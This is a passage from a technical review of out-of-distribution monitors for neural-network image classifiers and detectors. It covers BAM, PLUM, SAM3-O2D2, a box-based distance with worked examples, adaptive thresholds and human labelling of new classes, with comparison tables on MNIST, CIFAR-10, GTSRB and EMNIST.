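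The paper groups objects by size because small objects can have larger distances than large ones even when both are familiar. In its example, familiar objects have an average distance of 10 if they are small and 0 if they are large, while unfamiliar objects average 12 and 2. Ranking all objects together gives an AUROC of 71%, because every large unfamiliar object ranks as more normal than the small familiar ones. Ranking each size separately raises the AUROC to 92%.

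The resulting method, PLUM, had an FPR95 of 24.35% on MS-COCO and 13.87% on OpenImages with a ResNet-50 detector trained on BDD100K, compared with 37.77% and 31.25% for BAM with a similar detector. The networks weren't identical, but VOS had similar results in both papers, so PLUM's advantage is probably real. Grouping also limits false alarms for each kind of object if the reference objects are comparable to new ones. With a 5% target on BDD100K, the false-alarm rate was between 2.6% and 5.8% in every group, compared with a range of 0% to 36.6% with a single ranking.

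Lee and colleagues also applied their distance to FC2, the layer that BAM monitors. With BDD100K as the familiar data, the AUROC averaged over the two unfamiliar datasets fell from 96.3% to 86.6%. With PASCAL VOC as the familiar data, it fell from 93.0% to 65.0%. BAM may therefore be monitoring a layer that has already lost useful information. An obvious next test would be to use boxes on the backbone features, grouped by object size.

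Another option is to check detections with a second model. *SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) gives the predicted class to SAM3, a separate vision model, and checks whether SAM3 finds such an object in the same place. This method accepted 6.56% of unfamiliar objects while rejecting 5.00% of familiar ones, and most of the familiar detections it rejected were the original detector's mistakes. Unlike BAM, it requires running a second model.

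Changing the detector itself reduced false detections the most. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned YOLOv10 on about 2,000 images of objects that resemble the known classes, treating them as background. On two new test sets for BDD100K, false detections fell from 1,367 to 218, while detection accuracy dropped by about one percentage point. A nearest-neighbour filter on the original detector left 734 false detections, and combining the filter with fine-tuning left 127.

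### A distance based on the box

The 2020 monitor cannot tell a person how confident it is or learn from a false alarm. For *Into the Unknown*, Lukina and colleagues replaced its yes-or-no answer with a distance. For a cluster with centre c, whose box has half-width rᵢ in coordinate i, the distance of a vector p is

d(p) = maxᵢ |pᵢ − cᵢ| / rᵢ.

If a class has several clusters, the monitor uses the smallest distance. It warns if the distance for the predicted class exceeds a threshold, which is initially 1. Dividing by rᵢ puts all coordinates on the same scale, which avoids the problem balls have when neurons have different ranges.

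In the worked example, class A has its mean at (0.40, 0.48) and half-widths of 0.11 and 0.03. The ordinary vector (0.536, 0.492) has a distance of 1.24 and the unfamiliar vector (0.20, 0.24) has a distance of 8, so a threshold of 2 would separate them.

A threshold of 1 doesn't exactly reproduce the original box, because the centre is the mean of the cluster instead of the middle of the box. The training vector (0.52, 0.48) has a distance of 1.09, so the new monitor would initially reject it. The 2020 guarantee that the monitor accepts its own training data therefore no longer holds.

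The method transforms the activations with PCA, or with kernel PCA for CIFAR-10, before clustering them. On MNIST, leaving out PCA lowered the monitor's precision (the share of its warnings that are correct). This is direct evidence that a projection can help a box-like monitor, but it comes from one dataset, and precision doesn't measure misses.

### Asking for labels and learning new classes

When the monitor raises a warning, the system shows a person the distance and prompts them for the correct label, and its next step depends on their answer.

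If the network was right, the warning was a false alarm. The system adjusts the monitor only if precision has fallen below 90%. It then recalculates the cluster centres and raises the threshold t for that class to

t + (d − t) · s* / s,

where d is the distance that caused the false alarm, s is the number of labelled examples of the class, and s* is the number needed to learn a new class. On MNIST, s* is 300. For an original class with 6,000 examples, a false alarm at distance 1.24 raises the threshold from 1 to only 1.012. For a newly learned class with 300 examples, it raises the threshold all the way to 1.24.

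If the network was wrong, the system stores the image with its correct label. It retrains the network once it has s* examples of a new class, or if accuracy falls below 95% of its original level. Retraining replaces the output layer with one that includes the new class, and the monitor gets new clusters. The system retrains only a copy of the network, which supports the monitoring, and leaves the original in place.

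Lukina and colleagues started with networks trained on about half of the classes in each dataset. They limited the number of questions to 5% of the training set's size, or 10% for EMNIST. The table gives each monitor's precision and then the number of classes the system had learned by the end.

| Dataset (total classes) | New distance | Fixed boxes | Softmax below 0.9 | Random warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
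| MNIST (10) | 81%, 10 | 60%, 10 | 71%, 10 | 48%, 6 |
| Fashion-MNIST (10) | 74%, 9 | 54%, 9 | 70%, 10 | 50%, 8 |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 75%, 10 | 61%, 10 | 53%, 10 | 41%, 10 |
| GTSRB (43) | 67%, 37 | 70%, 38 | 75%, 34 | 29%, 25 |
| EMNIST (47) | 81%, 42 | 71%, 47 | 69%, 47 | 39%, 47 |

The new distance had the highest precision and led to the fewest questions on four of the five datasets. The exception was GTSRB, where new traffic signs can look very similar to known ones. Better precision didn't mean faster learning, since a monitor that rarely warns can miss examples the system needs to learn from. On EMNIST, the system found all 47 classes with random warnings but only 42 with the new distance.

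The comparison also favours the new monitor because only its threshold could adapt. On MNIST, keeping the threshold fixed lowered the monitor's precision, so its gain over the boxes doesn't come from the distance formula alone.

Learning from so few examples lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the adapted network reached only 54%, compared with 79% for a network trained on all the data. On MNIST, the adapted network reached 97%. Rebuilding the monitor took about 41 minutes for CIFAR-10, mostly because of kernel PCA, and one minute for MNIST.

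### Training the network to suit the monitor

The 2023 extension also changes the network so that familiar vectors lie closer to their cluster centres. This allows a stricter threshold without more false alarms. The training loss is

L = αβL_d + (1 − α)L_N,

where L_d is the monitor's distance, L_N is the usual classification loss, and β brings the two to the same scale. The weight α depends on accuracy. With a minimum acceptable accuracy of 90%, α is 0.9 when the network classifies everything correctly, 0.68 at 95% accuracy and 0 at 90% or below. Training therefore returns to the original task whenever accuracy drops too far.

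In the labelling experiment, precision rose by only one percentage point on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and stayed at 67% on GTSRB, but the system learned 42 of the 43 traffic signs instead of 37. In separate tests without labelling, the monitor usually detected more novelties with the retrained networks, especially when several new classes appeared. False alarms fell on MNIST but sometimes rose on the other datasets.

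A softmax threshold would be simpler to maintain than a box monitor, because it needs no clusters and covers a new class as soon as the network has an output for it. But its warnings became more frequent over time in some tests, probably because the network's confidence was lower on classes it had learned from few examples. A nearest-neighbour detector, which Lukina and colleagues didn't test, could add a newly labelled image just by storing its activation vector, but it would need more memory and its checks would be slower.
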